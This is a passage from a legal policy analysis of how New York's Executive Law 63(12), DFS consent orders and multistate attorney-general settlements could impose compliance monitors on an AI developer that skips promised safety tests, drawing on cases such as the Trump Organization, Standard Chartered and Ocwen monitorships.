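A single unlawful act can violate California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), but New York's statute generally requires fraud or illegality to be repeated or persistent. It defines "repeated" broadly, to include both repetition of a "separate and distinct" fraudulent or illegal act and conduct that "affects more than one person." One misleading announcement that reached thousands of customers might therefore be enough. "Persistent" covers continuing an act, such as leaving a false claim on a website for months.

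The requirement still limits the attorney general somewhat. In *State v. Mohawk Arms Inc* (1975), the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, dismissed a case because the attorney general had described only one business transaction, concerning a German helmet.

#### Fraud without intent or reliance

Section 63(12) defines fraud to include deception, misrepresentation, concealment and false promises. In an ordinary fraud suit, the plaintiff must show that the defendant knew a statement was false and that someone justifiably relied on it and lost something as a result. The New York Appellate Division explained that under 63(12), the attorney general doesn't have to prove intent or reliance, only that the statement had "the capacity or tendency to deceive" or created an atmosphere conducive to fraud. The lead opinion also held that the state needs to prove its case only by a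 preponderance of the evidence, meaning that its version is more likely than not to be true.

#### Illegality under other laws

Like the UCL, 63(12) borrows violations of other laws. In the Trump case, the state proved illegality by showing that the defendants had committed misdemeanors such as falsifying business records. Because those crimes require an intent to defraud, the state had to prove intent for that part of the case. 63(12) doesn't add an intent requirement when the borrowed law has none.

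The underlying law doesn't have to concern fraud either. Engoron cited a 2021 ruling in the state's suit against Amazon, in which a federal judge wrote that other illegal conduct can also undermine a fair marketplace.

### Subpoenas and court orders

The statute authorizes the attorney general to issue subpoenas and take evidence, including after a lawsuit begins. Before suing Trump, Attorney General Letitia James's office reviewed millions of pages of documents and interviewed more than 65 witnesses. It also had to go to court to enforce its subpoenas.

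The subpoena power under 63(12) could be very useful against an AI developer, because New York's DIGIT office has no express subpoena power. But 63(12) supports investigations of suspected wrongdoing, not routine inspections. The Trump investigation began after a former executive testified to Congress about inflated assets, and the New York Appellate Division relied partly on that testimony when it rejected an earlier claim of selective prosecution. A report from a developer's safety staff could give the attorney general a similar reason to investigate.

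If the state wins, a court can order the company to stop the conduct and pay restitution and damages, and in an appropriate case can cancel its business certificate. The court may grant as much of the requested relief "as it may deem proper." The statute doesn't mention monitors or, unlike the UCL, receivers.

Executive Law 63(12) sets no fines, but the attorney general can add claims under New York's consumer protection law, which allows civil penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. *People v Nationwide Asset Servs., Inc* (NeMoyer, 2009) was a suit against debt relief companies under both statutes.

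### The monitor at the Trump Organization

James sued on September 21, 2022, alleging that Trump and his company had exaggerated his wealth in annual financial statements they gave to banks and insurers. The following month, her office asked for a monitor to oversee the company's financial disclosures until the case ended.

A party that wants an injunction before trial usually has to show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Engoron held that 63(12) exempted the state from this requirement, so it had to show only that it was likely to win and that the balance of fairness favored an order. Trump's lawyers objected that the company had never been late on a loan payment, which rebutted neither point.

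The evidence of false statements was strong. Trump's financial statements listed his 10,996-square-foot Manhattan apartment at 30,000 square feet. The statements also valued 12 rent-stabilized apartments at $50 million, although an appraiser had put them at $750,000. The defendants had offered no evidence from anyone with personal knowledge to rebut these examples.

In his order, as quoted by Bisnow, Engoron called a monitor "the most prudent and narrowly tailored mechanism" for preventing more fraud. The order also barred the defendants from disposing of certain assets without giving the court and James's office 14 days' notice. Trump's lawyers had compared the plan to nationalizing the company.

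The company opposed having a monitor, but on November 14 Engoron appointed Barbara Jones, a retired federal judge, to the role. Both sides had proposed her, according to Cohen (2022) in *Ex-special master in Giuliani case named watchdog of Trump Organization*, and the defendants never appealed the order. Three days later, Engoron instructed her to report any unusual, suspicious or fraudulent activity, according to Law & Crime.

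#### What the monitor found

Jones reported to the judge as well as the parties, so she could raise a problem without waiting for the attorney general to file a motion. Her protocol required the company to tell her about transfers of more than $5 million out of the trust that held Trump's assets. Her fifth report, *People v. Donald J. Trump, et al* (Jones, 2023), written after a year of monitoring, describes three unreported transfers of this kind, totaling about $40 million, which her team found by reviewing statements for 12 bank accounts. The company also had not promptly provided tax returns for six entities.

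The transfers turned out to have innocent explanations. The largest, $29 million to Trump, was for taxes. Jones wrote that the defendants were cooperating and generally complying, and they agreed to closer monitoring.

A monitor of an AI developer would need the same kind of direct access. If a company had to report each outside test, a monitor could probably detect that a test never happened by examining logs of who had used the unreleased model, but not by reading the company's reports alone.

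#### After the trial

In September 2023 Engoron found the defendants liable for fraud without a trial. After an 11-week trial on the remaining claims, he ordered them in February 2024 to pay about $464 million, including interest. He extended the monitorship for three years and required the company to hire an independent director of compliance. He also temporarily barred Trump and his two older sons from running New York companies.

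A month later the judge expanded the monitor's powers. The Daily Beast's *Judge Gives Trump Organization’s Babysitter ‘Enhanced’ Control* reported that Jones could now review day-to-day operations, internal records and financial accounting.

### What the appeals court kept

The August 2025 ruling struck down the whole financial award and the sanctions against Trump's lawyers. In the lead opinion, Justice Peter Moulton called the payment an excessive fine because it went to the state instead of to victims and was far from a reasonable estimate of what the defendants had gained by fraud.

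Moulton upheld the monitor, and the requirement that the defendants pay for it, along with the other nonfinancial orders. A court can issue a permanent injunction under 63(12) if the evidence as a whole shows a reasonable likelihood of further violations. Moulton found that likelihood in several facts:

- the defendants had inflated the values of numerous assets in every statement from 2014 to 2021
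- Trump testified that nothing had changed his mind about the work of the executives who prepared them
- some of the defendants had been involved in four earlier matters involving alleged or proven misconduct
- the monitor had reported that the company still lacked adequate internal controls over its financial reporting

Moulton also thought a monitor could deter other companies more effectively than a single payment. "Its intrusiveness is its strength," he wrote.

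The ruling has limited weight as a precedent on monitors because only one of the other four judges joined Moulton's opinion. Two wanted a new trial and didn't consider whether the monitor was justified. They agreed to the outcome only so that the parties could appeal. The fifth judge would have dismissed the case. However, four of the five agreed that 63(12) gave the attorney general the power to sue.

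Both sides wanted New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, to review the case. James said she would appeal, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s $464 Million NY Civil Fraud Penalty Tossed on Appeal*. *17 State Attorneys General Urge NY Court to Uphold Business Fraud Suit Against Trump* (Simpson, 2026) reported in early November that Trump's appeal was pending. The Court of Appeals does not appear to have ruled since.

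Trump's lawyers argue that the state had previously used 63(12) only against widespread deception that harmed consumers, while the lenders and insurers in this case were sophisticated and never complained. The 17 attorneys general supporting New York reply that states often act against fraud without a complaint from the people directly involved.

If the court accepted Trump's argument, the attorney general could probably still sue over a false safety claim made to the public, but a missed test that harmed no consumers would be harder to challenge. The state would answer that the legislature passed the RAISE Act to protect the public from these risks.

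### Why a judge refused to appoint a monitor for the NRA

In 2024 another Manhattan judge refused James's request for a monitor at the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group. She had sued the NRA mainly under charity and nonprofit laws, not 63(12). That February a jury found that the NRA had mismanaged its charitable assets and that its longtime leader, Wayne LaPierre, had misspent millions of dollars.

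The judge decided on nonfinancial remedies after a second phase of the trial in July. He barred LaPierre from paid positions at the NRA for 10 years, but concluded that a monitor would be costly and disruptive without enough benefit. He also worried that government oversight of a political advocacy group could discourage it from speaking freely.

A monitor had less to add at the NRA than at the Trump Organization. LaPierre had resigned just before the NRA trial, and the group had started to change its practices. Trump's family still controlled the Trump Organization, and Trump defended its financial statements at trial. An AI developer facing a request for a monitor could improve its chances of avoiding one by removing whoever made a false safety claim and showing that its new controls worked. It could also argue that a monitor would threaten its speech, though this argument is weaker for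 a company that sells access to a model than for an advocacy group.

### Monitors and technology companies

The closest example of a contested monitor at a technology company is from the federal antitrust case against Apple over e-book prices, brought by the US Justice Department and more than 30 states and territories. In 2013, after a trial, a federal judge in Manhattan appointed a monitor for two years. Apple fought the appointment, complaining about the monitor's fees and demands to interview senior executives.

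In 2014, a federal appeals court let the monitor continue but interpreted his role narrowly. He could assess Apple's antitrust compliance program and how the company taught it to employees, but not investigate whether employees were obeying the law. A monitor with the same role at an AI developer could confirm that the developer had a policy on outside testing without finding out whether any testing took place. To check that, the attorney general would need an order that clearly gave the monitor access to evidence of the tests themselves.

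New York also sought a monitor at a technology company under 63(12) but did not get one. James sued Amazon in 2021 over its COVID-19 precautions at two New York City facilities and later asked the court to appoint a monitor. A state appeals court dismissed the suit in 2022, mainly because federal labor law displaced the state's claims.

### Whether RAISE Act violations count as illegality

Repeatedly violating the RAISE Act's duty to follow a published safety framework seems to fit the ordinary meaning of repeated illegal acts. The dispute would be over whether the legislature meant civil penalties to be the only consequence.

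#### The developer's argument

A developer opposing an injunction under section 63(12) would first cite the March 2026 amendments, which removed the injunction clause from the text Governor Hochul had already signed. That removal is stronger evidence than California's history, because SB 1047 never became law. The developer could then argue that legislators gave up injunctions as part of a compromise and that 63(12) would restore them, possibly with a monitor whose fees exceeded the RAISE Act's penalties.

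The developer could also point to other New York laws. One statute on the New York State Senate site provides that repeated violations count as "persistent fraud or illegality" under 63(12) and lets the attorney general seek an injunction. Another on the site has almost the same wording. The RAISE Act's penalty clause, by contrast, provides only for civil penalties.

#### The attorney general's argument

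The attorney general would respond by citing the RAISE Act's savings clause, which preserves remedies under existing law. Section 63(12) was already 70 years old when Hochul signed the amendments. Legislators may have removed the injunction clause because they thought it unnecessary, or because they wanted to limit injunctions to repeated violations, the only kind 63(12) covers.

The express links to 63(12) in other statutes don't show that a link is necessary. New York's criminal laws on false business records carry their own punishments, and the courts in the Trump case still treated violations of them as illegality under 63(12). Engoron quoted the Court of Appeals' statement that 63(12) expands the available remedies by letting the attorney general "redress liabilities recognized elsewhere in the law." One of the linked statutes also has a civil penalty of $500 per violation, so legislators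 evidently saw no conflict between a fixed penalty and an injunction.

The attorney general has the better argument, but it is less secure than California's because 63(12) has no cumulative-remedies clause like the UCL's. A New York court would therefore have to rely mainly on the RAISE Act's savings clause, and it might give some weight to the deletion of the injunction power.

### Whether misleading safety claims count as fraud

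The state could avoid most of that dispute by suing over fraud, because a false safety claim can violate 63(12) even when the RAISE Act doesn't apply. For example, the attorney general could challenge a false claim made in 2026, before the RAISE Act takes effect.

The low standard of proof would help the state if a company falsely announced that outside experts had tested a model. The state wouldn't need to show that a customer believed the announcement or that an executive knew it was false. Customer satisfaction wouldn't be a defense either, at least under the current appellate ruling. In Moulton's view, the attorney general could act before fraud caused wider damage, even though the banks had made money on their loans to Trump.

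A missed test is harder to describe as fraud if the company never claimed to have run it. The attorney general could argue that the framework contained a "false promise." The company would reply that it meant to keep the promise when it published the framework, and that breaking a promise later doesn't make the promise fraudulent. That reply is fairly strong for the first missed test. The state's claim would be much stronger if executives had decided to skip outside testing for all future models but left the promise on the company's website.

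The claim would also have to matter to its audience. In the Trump appeal, the parties disputed whether the state had to prove that a false statement was material, but Moulton found the exaggerations material. The state lost on this point in *People v. Exxon Mobil Corp.* (2019), where it accused Exxon of misleading investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate regulation. After a trial, the judge found that the state hadn't proved any material misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor.

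An AI developer could similarly argue that customers who use its model to write emails don't care whether anyone tested whether it could help with pathogens. The state's best witnesses would probably be business customers that asked about safety testing before signing a contract.

#### The good-faith exception

Section 63(12) has no equivalent of the RAISE Act's good-faith exception. Suppose a company's testing contractor told it that a test was complete, and the company reasonably repeated this in public. The RAISE Act would protect the statement, but the attorney general could still try to sue under 63(12).

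The developer would cite *People v. Grasso* (2008), in which the Court of Appeals rejected several of the attorney general's claims over the pay of a former chairman of the New York Stock Exchange. Those claims would have let the state recover money without proving the fault required by the law on nonprofits. The case helps the developer but is distinguishable because the rejected claims, unlike a claim under 63(12), didn't rest on a statute. Even if the court allowed the claim, a judge would have little reason to impose a monitor on a company that had made a reasonable mistake.

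### The hypothetical developer under 63(12)

Suppose the hypothetical developer made its two untested releases and its false claim of compliance in 2027.

As under SB 53, the parties would dispute whether the two missed tests were one violation or two. The Trump rulings support the state by analogy because they treated each use of a false financial statement as a separate wrong, even when the underlying loan was the same. The attorney general could also cite the false claim as a third act and, if customers saw it, as conduct affecting more than one person.

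The table shows how the result might change with the facts. It assumes that RAISE Act violations count as illegality.

| What the developer does | Is there repeated or persistent illegality? | Is there a fraud claim? | Would a court impose a monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses one test in 2027 and says nothing | Doubtful, because there is only one act | Weak | Very unlikely |
| Misses one test in 2027, then publicly claims compliance | Probably, because there are two violations | Strong | Unlikely |
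| Misses two tests in 2027 and says nothing | Yes | Weak, unless it had already abandoned the promise | Unlikely |
| Misses two tests in 2027, then publicly claims compliance | Yes | Strong | Possible, but less likely than not |
| Does the same, and executives hide records or insist they owed no tests | Yes | Very strong | Realistic |
| Misses two tests in 2026 and falsely tells one customer that it complied | No, because the RAISE Act was not yet in force | Doubtful, because there is one statement to one person | Very unlikely |

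In the case in the fourth row, the state could easily satisfy the "repeated" requirement and would probably get an injunction. A monitor is less likely because two missed tests in one year make a much shorter history than the yearly false statements in the Trump case, and this developer has no earlier violations. As in California, the judge might first require proof of testing before each release.

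New York's biggest advantage over California may be that the attorney general could ask for a monitor at the start of the case without proving irreparable harm, if she showed that she was likely to win. An order modeled on Engoron's might require the company to give 14 days' notice before a third release and let the monitor see the testing contract and usage logs. The company could still release the model, but it would have trouble hiding another missed test.

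Recovering the profits from the untested releases would be harder. If skipping the tests let the company sell a model six weeks early and earn $40 million in that time, the state couldn't simply claim the full amount. Moulton rejected a similar claim to the profits from a Trump hotel because the state hadn't distinguished the gains due to fraud from those due to legitimate business skill. The RAISE Act's penalties don't require that calculation.

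## Monitors imposed by the New York Department of Financial Services

The New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) can impose a monitor on a company without a judge's approval. It usually does so through a consent order, in which the company accepts the monitor to end an investigation. DFS has used this method with a global bank, a mortgage company and the owner of a payment app, all of which needed a DFS license to do business in New York. An AI developer doesn't need such a license, so it is unclear whether DIGIT, the DFS office that administers the RAISE Act, could get a similar agreement from one.

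### From an examination to a consent order

Block, which owns the payment service Cash App, has held a New York money transmission license since 2013 and a virtual currency license since 2018. DFS examined both businesses for periods ending in September 2022, then opened an enforcement investigation. NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2025) lists many weaknesses, including these:

- Block's backlog of alerts about possibly suspicious transactions grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 in 2020.
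- For one of its two screening vendors, Block's system didn't automatically block a Bitcoin payment until the recipient's wallet had more than 10 percent exposure to wallets connected with terrorism.
- About 25 to 30 people in a Russian criminal network opened 8,359 Cash App accounts before Block detected them.
- Block tested its disaster recovery plan every year, but DFS found no evidence that qualified people had observed the tests, as its rules require.

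The unobserved recovery tests closely resemble the missing outside tests in the hypothetical AI case. DFS found the problem because its staff could ask Block for proof and because a regulation, not just Block's own policy, required observers.

In April 2025 Block agreed to pay $40 million and hire a monitor. DFS acted under sections 39 and 44 of the state's Banking Law. Section 39 lets the superintendent, who heads DFS, order a licensed company to appear and explain an apparent violation, and section 44 authorizes penalties. The superintendent can also revoke a license.

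DFS selects Block's monitor, who reports to DFS. The monitor reviews the company's controls, recommends changes and oversees the corrections. If needed, the monitor can access all transactions since January 2021. The term is 12 months, but DFS can extend it at its sole discretion.

Block also agreed that no outside court could review the order. If DFS notifies Block that it believes Block has materially breached the order, Block has 10 days from receiving the notice to appear and show otherwise. If Block can't, DFS may treat that as evidence of a breach and use all its powers under the Banking Law and the Financial Services Law.

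The order doesn't require anyone to publish the monitor's report, so outsiders may never learn what the monitor found or what Block changed.

### Standard Chartered

On August 6, 2012, DFS threatened to revoke the New York license of Standard Chartered, a British bank. DFS's *Order Pursuant to Banking Law § 39* (2012) accused the bank of hiding from US regulators about 60,000 transactions for Iranian clients, worth at least $250 billion. It gave the bank days to explain why DFS should not revoke its license or suspend its dollar clearing, the processing of dollar payments through a US bank. The New York branch cleared about $190 billion a day.

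DFS also ordered the bank to accept and pay for a monitor immediately, citing sections 36(4) and 39(5) of the Banking Law and section 206(c) of the Financial Services Law. It cited section 40(2) of the Banking Law for the possible suspension. The bank settled eight days later, before the hearing, so the case didn't test whether the sections cited for the monitor let DFS impose one on a bank that refuses.

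Under the terms announced in *Statement from Benjamin M. Lawsky, Superintendent of Financial Services, Regarding Standard Chartered* (2012), the bank would pay $340 million and install a monitor for at least two years. DFS would also place its own examiners at the bank.

#### What the monitor found

The monitor tested the software that the New York branch used to flag suspicious transactions. Most of the detection rules didn't match the bank's rulebook, and the software missed many potentially high-risk transactions, especially from Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. NYDFS (2014) blamed the bank's inadequate testing and auditing.

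In August 2014 the bank agreed to pay another $300 million and keep the monitor for two more years. It also had to stop clearing dollars for high-risk retail business clients of its Hong Kong subsidiary, and its New York branch needed DFS's approval to open dollar accounts for new customers. These restrictions lasted until the monitor approved the detection rules. The monitor therefore partly controlled when the bank could resume profitable business, whereas an auditor under Illinois's SB 315 has no comparable influence.

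The bank and DFS extended the monitor's term again in 2016. The term was due to end on December 31, 2018, and a consultant chosen by DFS would start the next day (Hamblin, 2018, *Monitoring for Standard Chartered ends in New York*). The extensions lengthened the original two-year term to about six years.

#### What continued during the monitorship

A third case shows the limits of the monitor's work. NYDFS's *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44* (2019) found that the bank processed nearly 15,000 illegal payments for Iranian parties, worth more than $600 million, from November 2008 to July 2014. Several dozen took place as late as 2014, when the monitor was already examining the bank's systems. The bank paid another $180 million, which brought its NYDFS penalties to $820 million.

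Many of the payment requests had reached the bank by fax or through its online banking system. Staff discovered in March 2012 that dozens of clients were using online accounts from Iran, but the bank didn't fully block that access until July 2014. The bank eventually blocked faxes from Iran to its Dubai branch, which took less than a week.

The monitor's main job was to evaluate the New York branch, but the worst gaps were in Dubai. Similarly, a monitor at an AI developer might never see a dangerous model that the company used internally if the order covered only tests before public release.

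### Ocwen

In 2011 Ocwen, a mortgage company that collected payments and handled foreclosures, agreed with DFS to follow certain practices to protect borrowers. DFS found in a June 2012 examination that Ocwen had broken the agreement, so that December the company consented to a monitor for two years. According to MortgageOrb's *New York Installs Compliance Monitor For Ocwen*, it had 20 days to find one acceptable to DFS.

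The monitor didn't begin work until July 2013, seven months after the order. The same delay would matter more at an AI company, which might release several models in the meantime.

According to NYDFS's *Consent Order Pursuant to New York Banking Law § 44*, signed in December 2014, the monitor reviewed 478 New York loans on which Ocwen had foreclosed and found 1,358 legal violations, nearly three per loan. Ocwen had also been sending backdated letters for years. Some borrowers had 30 days from the date on the letter to appeal the denial of a loan modification, but the letter arrived after the 30 days had passed. An employee had warned the vice president of compliance about the dates, and the company ignored the warning for five months.

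The monitor found that Ocwen's chief risk officer held the same job at a related company that sold services to Ocwen. DFS's wider review found that Ocwen's chairman, William Erbey, also chaired that company and three other related ones, and had helped approve transactions that benefited those companies.

Under the 2014 order Ocwen paid $150 million, a third of it as restitution to borrowers, and Erbey resigned. Ocwen also accepted a second monitor with broader powers, whom DFS would select "in its sole discretion." The second monitor:

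- had immediate access to relevant staff and records, including overseas
- sent reports to DFS and Ocwen every month, with fuller ones every quarter
- set standards that Ocwen had to meet before it could buy the rights to handle more mortgages
- advised the board on whether to dismiss senior managers

Ocwen had to pay the monitor's reasonable costs for two years, and DFS could add a third year. DFS would decide any dispute about what the monitor could examine.

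National Mortgage Professional's *Progress at Ocwen Continues* (2017) reported that the monitorship would end on April 14, 2017, under a new consent order. According to Asset Securitization Report's *NY deal could allow Ocwen to purchase MSRs again*, DFS could then lift the limits on Ocwen's purchases after another examination.

### Consultants who softened their reports

An outside reviewer is useful only if the company can't edit the findings. In two cases involving Standard Chartered, DFS concluded that consultants had let the bank edit theirs. The bank had hired both consultants, and neither was a monitor chosen by DFS.

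#### Deloitte

A 2004 agreement with regulators required Standard Chartered to hire an independent consultant to review its past transactions, and the bank chose Deloitte. In its 2012 order, DFS alleged that Deloitte gave Standard Chartered confidential reports about two other banks and, at Standard Chartered's request, omitted from its report a reference to payments that might have exposed the bank's Iranian business. A Deloitte partner wrote in an email, "That is why I drafted the watered-down version." Regulators lifted the 2004 agreement in 2007, partly because of Deloitte's report.

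Under the settlement that followed, Deloitte's consulting arm paid $10 million, accepted a one-year suspension from consulting work at companies regulated by DFS, and adopted a new code of conduct (Orrick, 2013). The new rules require consultants to identify bank employees who comment on their work and to disclose important disagreements, according to The Irish Times' *Deloitte agrees to one-year suspension*. Accounting Today's *New York State Suspends Deloitte FAS from Bank Consulting for a Year* reported that DFS intended the reforms as a model for every consultant it retains or approves.

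These rules don't stop a company from commenting on a draft, which can help correct factual errors, but they make it easier for DFS to see who asked for a change.

#### Promontory

Promontory Financial Group, a consulting firm, earned $54.5 million from a review of Standard Chartered's transactions in 2010 and 2011. NYDFS later relied partly on that work when it decided the bank's first penalty. NYDFS's *Report on Investigation of Promontory Financial Group, LLC* (2015) found that the firm had repeatedly softened its reports, often at the request of the bank or its lawyers.

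For example, Promontory replaced the label "potential violations" with a longer, vaguer phrase at the request of the bank's lawyers. It also left out timelines for the Dubai branch, where potential violations had risen more than eightfold from 2001 to 2004, but included them for the Jersey branch, where potential violations had fallen. Promontory's employees testified that the lawyers objected to the word "violation" because it was too close to a technical term the US Treasury used, and because Promontory shouldn't make legal judgments. That explanation is somewhat persuasive for the label, but it doesn't explain why Promontory left out the Dubai timelines.

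DFS responded by announcing that it intended to deny Promontory access to confidential supervisory information under section 36(10) of the Banking Law. A consultant can do little regulatory work for a bank without that information. Promontory soon settled. According to ACSS, an association of sanctions specialists, it paid $15 million, took on no new work requiring such access for six months, and agreed that some of its actions had not met DFS's current requirements. In its *Agreement* with DFS, Promontory also acknowledged that its reports to the department must be objective and reflect its "best independent judgment."

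DFS can reduce this problem by choosing the monitor itself, as it did with Block. But the company still pays the monitor, and a monitoring firm may hope for consulting work from similar companies later.

### Whether monitors change conduct

The monitors at Standard Chartered and Ocwen were good at finding violations, but their effect on the companies is harder to judge. DFS credited Standard Chartered with significant improvements from about 2014, but by then the bank had hired new compliance leaders and was under investigation by several authorities, either of which could also explain the improvements.

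Researchers have the same difficulty when they compare larger groups of companies. Authorities tend to install monitors at companies with bad records, and those companies may still break the law more often than others even if the monitors help. Monitors also uncover violations that would otherwise have stayed hidden, so a rise in recorded violations may mean the monitoring is working.

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department had no performance measures for the agreements it used to settle corporate criminal cases. Some of those agreements required monitors.

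Better evidence is available on auditors. In 2013 the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results of a two-year experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and sent other teams to recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

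The experiment supports letting an authority choose the reviewer and control the payment, but it can't show which change mattered most because the researchers made both at the same time. Pollution is easier to measure than the adequacy of an AI company's safeguards, and these auditors made occasional visits, while a monitor stays at one company for months or years. But when a monitor checks whether a promised test took place, the task is factual, like measuring pollution.

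### Why a license matters

The money at stake doesn't fully explain why companies accept DFS monitors. Block's $40 million penalty was about 0.18 percent of its 2023 revenue of $21.9 billion, while the hypothetical AI developer's maximum RAISE Act penalty of $7 million would be 0.35 percent of its revenue. Block might have faced a larger penalty if it had fought DFS, but it also had to keep working with the agency, which could revoke its licenses.

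DIGIT has much less to offer or threaten. The table compares its position with the powers DFS has used or cited in these cases.

| Source of pressure | DFS and a licensed financial company | DIGIT and a large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | DFS can revoke the license | The developer must register and pay its share of DIGIT's costs |
| Inspection | DFS examines the company | No express power |
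| Direct penalties | Tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in these cases | $1,000 a day over registration, or the amount of any unpaid fees |
| Limits on growth | DFS restricted new accounts and purchases through consent orders | No express power |
| Outside reviewers | DFS can deny them confidential information about banks | No express power |
| Help from other authorities | DFS can work with prosecutors and federal regulators | DIGIT can refer a case to the attorney general |

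#### Whether registration is a kind of license

DIGIT could try to use the registration rule in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) as a licensing requirement. It could ask on the registration form whether the developer has an outside reviewer and treat an incomplete answer as a failure to register. But a developer could answer "no" and still be registered.

A developer that refused to register would be in a weaker position, because every day of operation in New York might be illegal. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction under Executive Law 63(12). The developer could probably end that dispute by filing the form and paying what it owed.

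#### Whether DFS's general powers apply

DIGIT would have much more influence if the superintendent could use the Banking Law or the Financial Services Law against AI developers. In a summary written before the act's final text was available, the law firm Alston & Bird said that DFS now had "direct regulatory authority" over large AI developers, including those outside finance. But the firm also said that only the attorney general could enforce the act.

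The Financial Services Law refers in places to powers that the superintendent has under other laws. Because the legislature put DIGIT inside DFS, the department could argue that the RAISE Act is one of these laws, and that the superintendent's usual methods of investigation and settlement therefore apply under the Act.

The argument against this is stronger. The RAISE Act is outside the financial laws, and the final text from the New York State Senate directs the office to implement "this article." The Financial Services Law lets the superintendent make rules and issue orders involving financial products and services, which don't include training a language model. A reference to powers under other laws would let the superintendent use whatever powers the RAISE Act grants but wouldn't add an examination power that the act leaves out.

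DFS might have more authority over a developer that also runs a licensed business. Some large technology companies have payment subsidiaries that need money transmission licenses. If such a subsidiary used an unsafe model to screen customers, DFS could examine that use and perhaps demand a monitor for it. But DFS would have trouble extending the monitor's review to the parent company's tests for biological weapons risk.

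DFS could also put pressure on developers through their customers. Banks and insurers buy AI models, and DFS can examine how they manage the risks of relying on outside suppliers. If it told them to ask for proof of safety testing, a developer that wanted their business might accept outside review. But the banks would probably care more about data security and wrong answers than about catastrophic risk.

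A pending bill would give DIGIT a larger role without making it a licensing agency. According to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026), which listed the bill as still in committee, Senator Gounardes introduced it in May 2026 to require the office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks. DIGIT could then object to a weak framework even if the developer followed it. To get a developer to agree to a monitor on the terms that Block accepted, DIGIT would still need a serious penalty or restriction that it could lift in exchange.

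### Whether a developer would agree anyway

Suppose DIGIT learns in 2027 about the hypothetical developer's two untested releases and its false claim of compliance. It proposes appointing a monitor for two years to review only outside testing.

#### Reasons to accept

The developer might accept a monitor because DIGIT could otherwise refer the matter to the attorney general, who could seek penalties, internal documents and a court-appointed monitor. By negotiating early, the developer could limit what the monitor examines, protect its model weights and perhaps help choose the monitor.

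The request would also have some precedent, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already let outside evaluators work inside their companies. A developer that had made a false safety claim might want a credible outsider to confirm that it had improved, particularly before a major release or a sale of shares. The developer would also have to deal with DIGIT for years over reports, fees and future rules.

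#### Reasons to refuse

The developer's lawyers would probably point out that DIGIT has little to settle, because it can't penalize these violations itself. If a monitor cost $4 million a year, two years of monitoring would cost $8 million, more than the $7 million maximum penalty. The company might prefer to pay the penalty or make the state prove its case.

Standard Chartered's monitorship was planned for two years and lasted six, which would make an AI developer more cautious. The developer would have good reason to reject a clause that let DIGIT extend the term at its sole discretion.

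An agreement with DIGIT also might not end the case. The consent orders with Block, Ocwen and Standard Chartered don't bind other state agencies or law enforcement authorities. If DIGIT used the same wording, the developer could accept a monitor and still face a lawsuit from the attorney general, who might use the monitor's findings as evidence. A sensible developer would insist that the attorney general also sign the agreement.

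#### Making the agreement enforceable

Even if the developer agreed to a monitor, DIGIT might not be able to enforce the agreement. DFS can use its Banking Law powers against a bank that breaches a consent order, but if an AI developer stopped cooperating with its monitor, DIGIT would have to rely on ordinary contract law or on the registration penalties, which probably wouldn't apply.

The developer could write the monitor's role into its published safety framework, promising to let the monitor see the testing contracts and usage logs and interview staff for two years. Refusing access would then violate the RAISE Act, and the attorney general could sue for a penalty. The developer would also have to promise DIGIT not to remove that section before the two years end.

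I think a developer in this position would probably refuse if DIGIT were acting alone, but its answer could easily change if the attorney general had already prepared a lawsuit.

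## Multistate attorney-general settlements with monitors

When dozens of state attorneys general settle with a company together, they can obtain a monitor that none could be sure of winning in court. They did this with the largest mortgage servicers in 2012 and the largest opioid distributors in 2021. Although only three states have frontier AI laws, every state has a consumer protection law, so any attorney general could investigate an AI developer that falsely claimed outside experts had tested its models.

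### How a multistate case works

A multistate case often begins when several attorneys general find they are investigating the same company. They form an executive committee, usually of the states with the most staff or the best evidence, to lead the investigation and negotiate for the group. Members sign a confidentiality agreement so they can share documents. Each state still uses its own legal powers, usually under a consumer protection law that bans unfair or deceptive practices and lets the attorney general issue subpoenas.

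If the committee and the company agree on one set of terms, each state decides whether to join. Each participating attorney general usually files a complaint and a consent judgment, nearly identical across states, in a court in their own state. Once a judge signs the judgment, a breach can be contempt of that court. Some states instead accept a written assurance from the company, which may be harder to enforce.

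A multistate settlement lets the company end many investigations at once and follow one set of rules. A small state benefits from an investigation it could not have afforded on its own. But the committee needs terms that dozens of elected officials will accept, so a state that wants tougher ones may have to sue alone.

### Why a settlement can go further than a statute

Settlements can include terms that no consumer protection law sets, such as a maximum error rate for foreclosures or a database of opioid shipments, because the company consents to them. In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a federal court may approve a consent decree that provides broader relief than the court could have ordered after a trial. The decree must resolve a dispute within the court's jurisdiction, stay within the general scope of the case and further the aims of the law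 on which the case is based. State courts apply their own rules, but they also routinely approve terms they might not have imposed.

If an AI developer consented to a monitor, the states would not have to argue over whether California's Unfair Competition Law or New York's Executive Law 63(12) allows one. The developer could also agree to keep its testing promises unchanged for several years, which a court might hesitate to order.

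### Three designs

| | National Mortgage Settlement (2012) | Opioid distributor settlement (2021) | Equifax data breach settlement (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | Ally, Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo | AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson | Equifax |
| **Authorities** | 49 states and the federal government | Most states and thousands of local governments | Two federal agencies, 48 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico |
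| **Money** | About $25 billion | Up to $21 billion over 18 years | Up to $700 million |
| **Length of oversight** | Three and a half years | Five years for the monitor, ten for most rules on conduct | 20 years under the federal order |
| **What the outsider checks** | Error rates on 29 metrics, later 33 | Limits on pharmacies' orders, suspicious orders and checks on customers | The whole information security program |
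| **Who receives the findings** | A federal court, a committee of authorities and the public | Mainly the states and the companies | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |

#### Mortgage servicers: error rates

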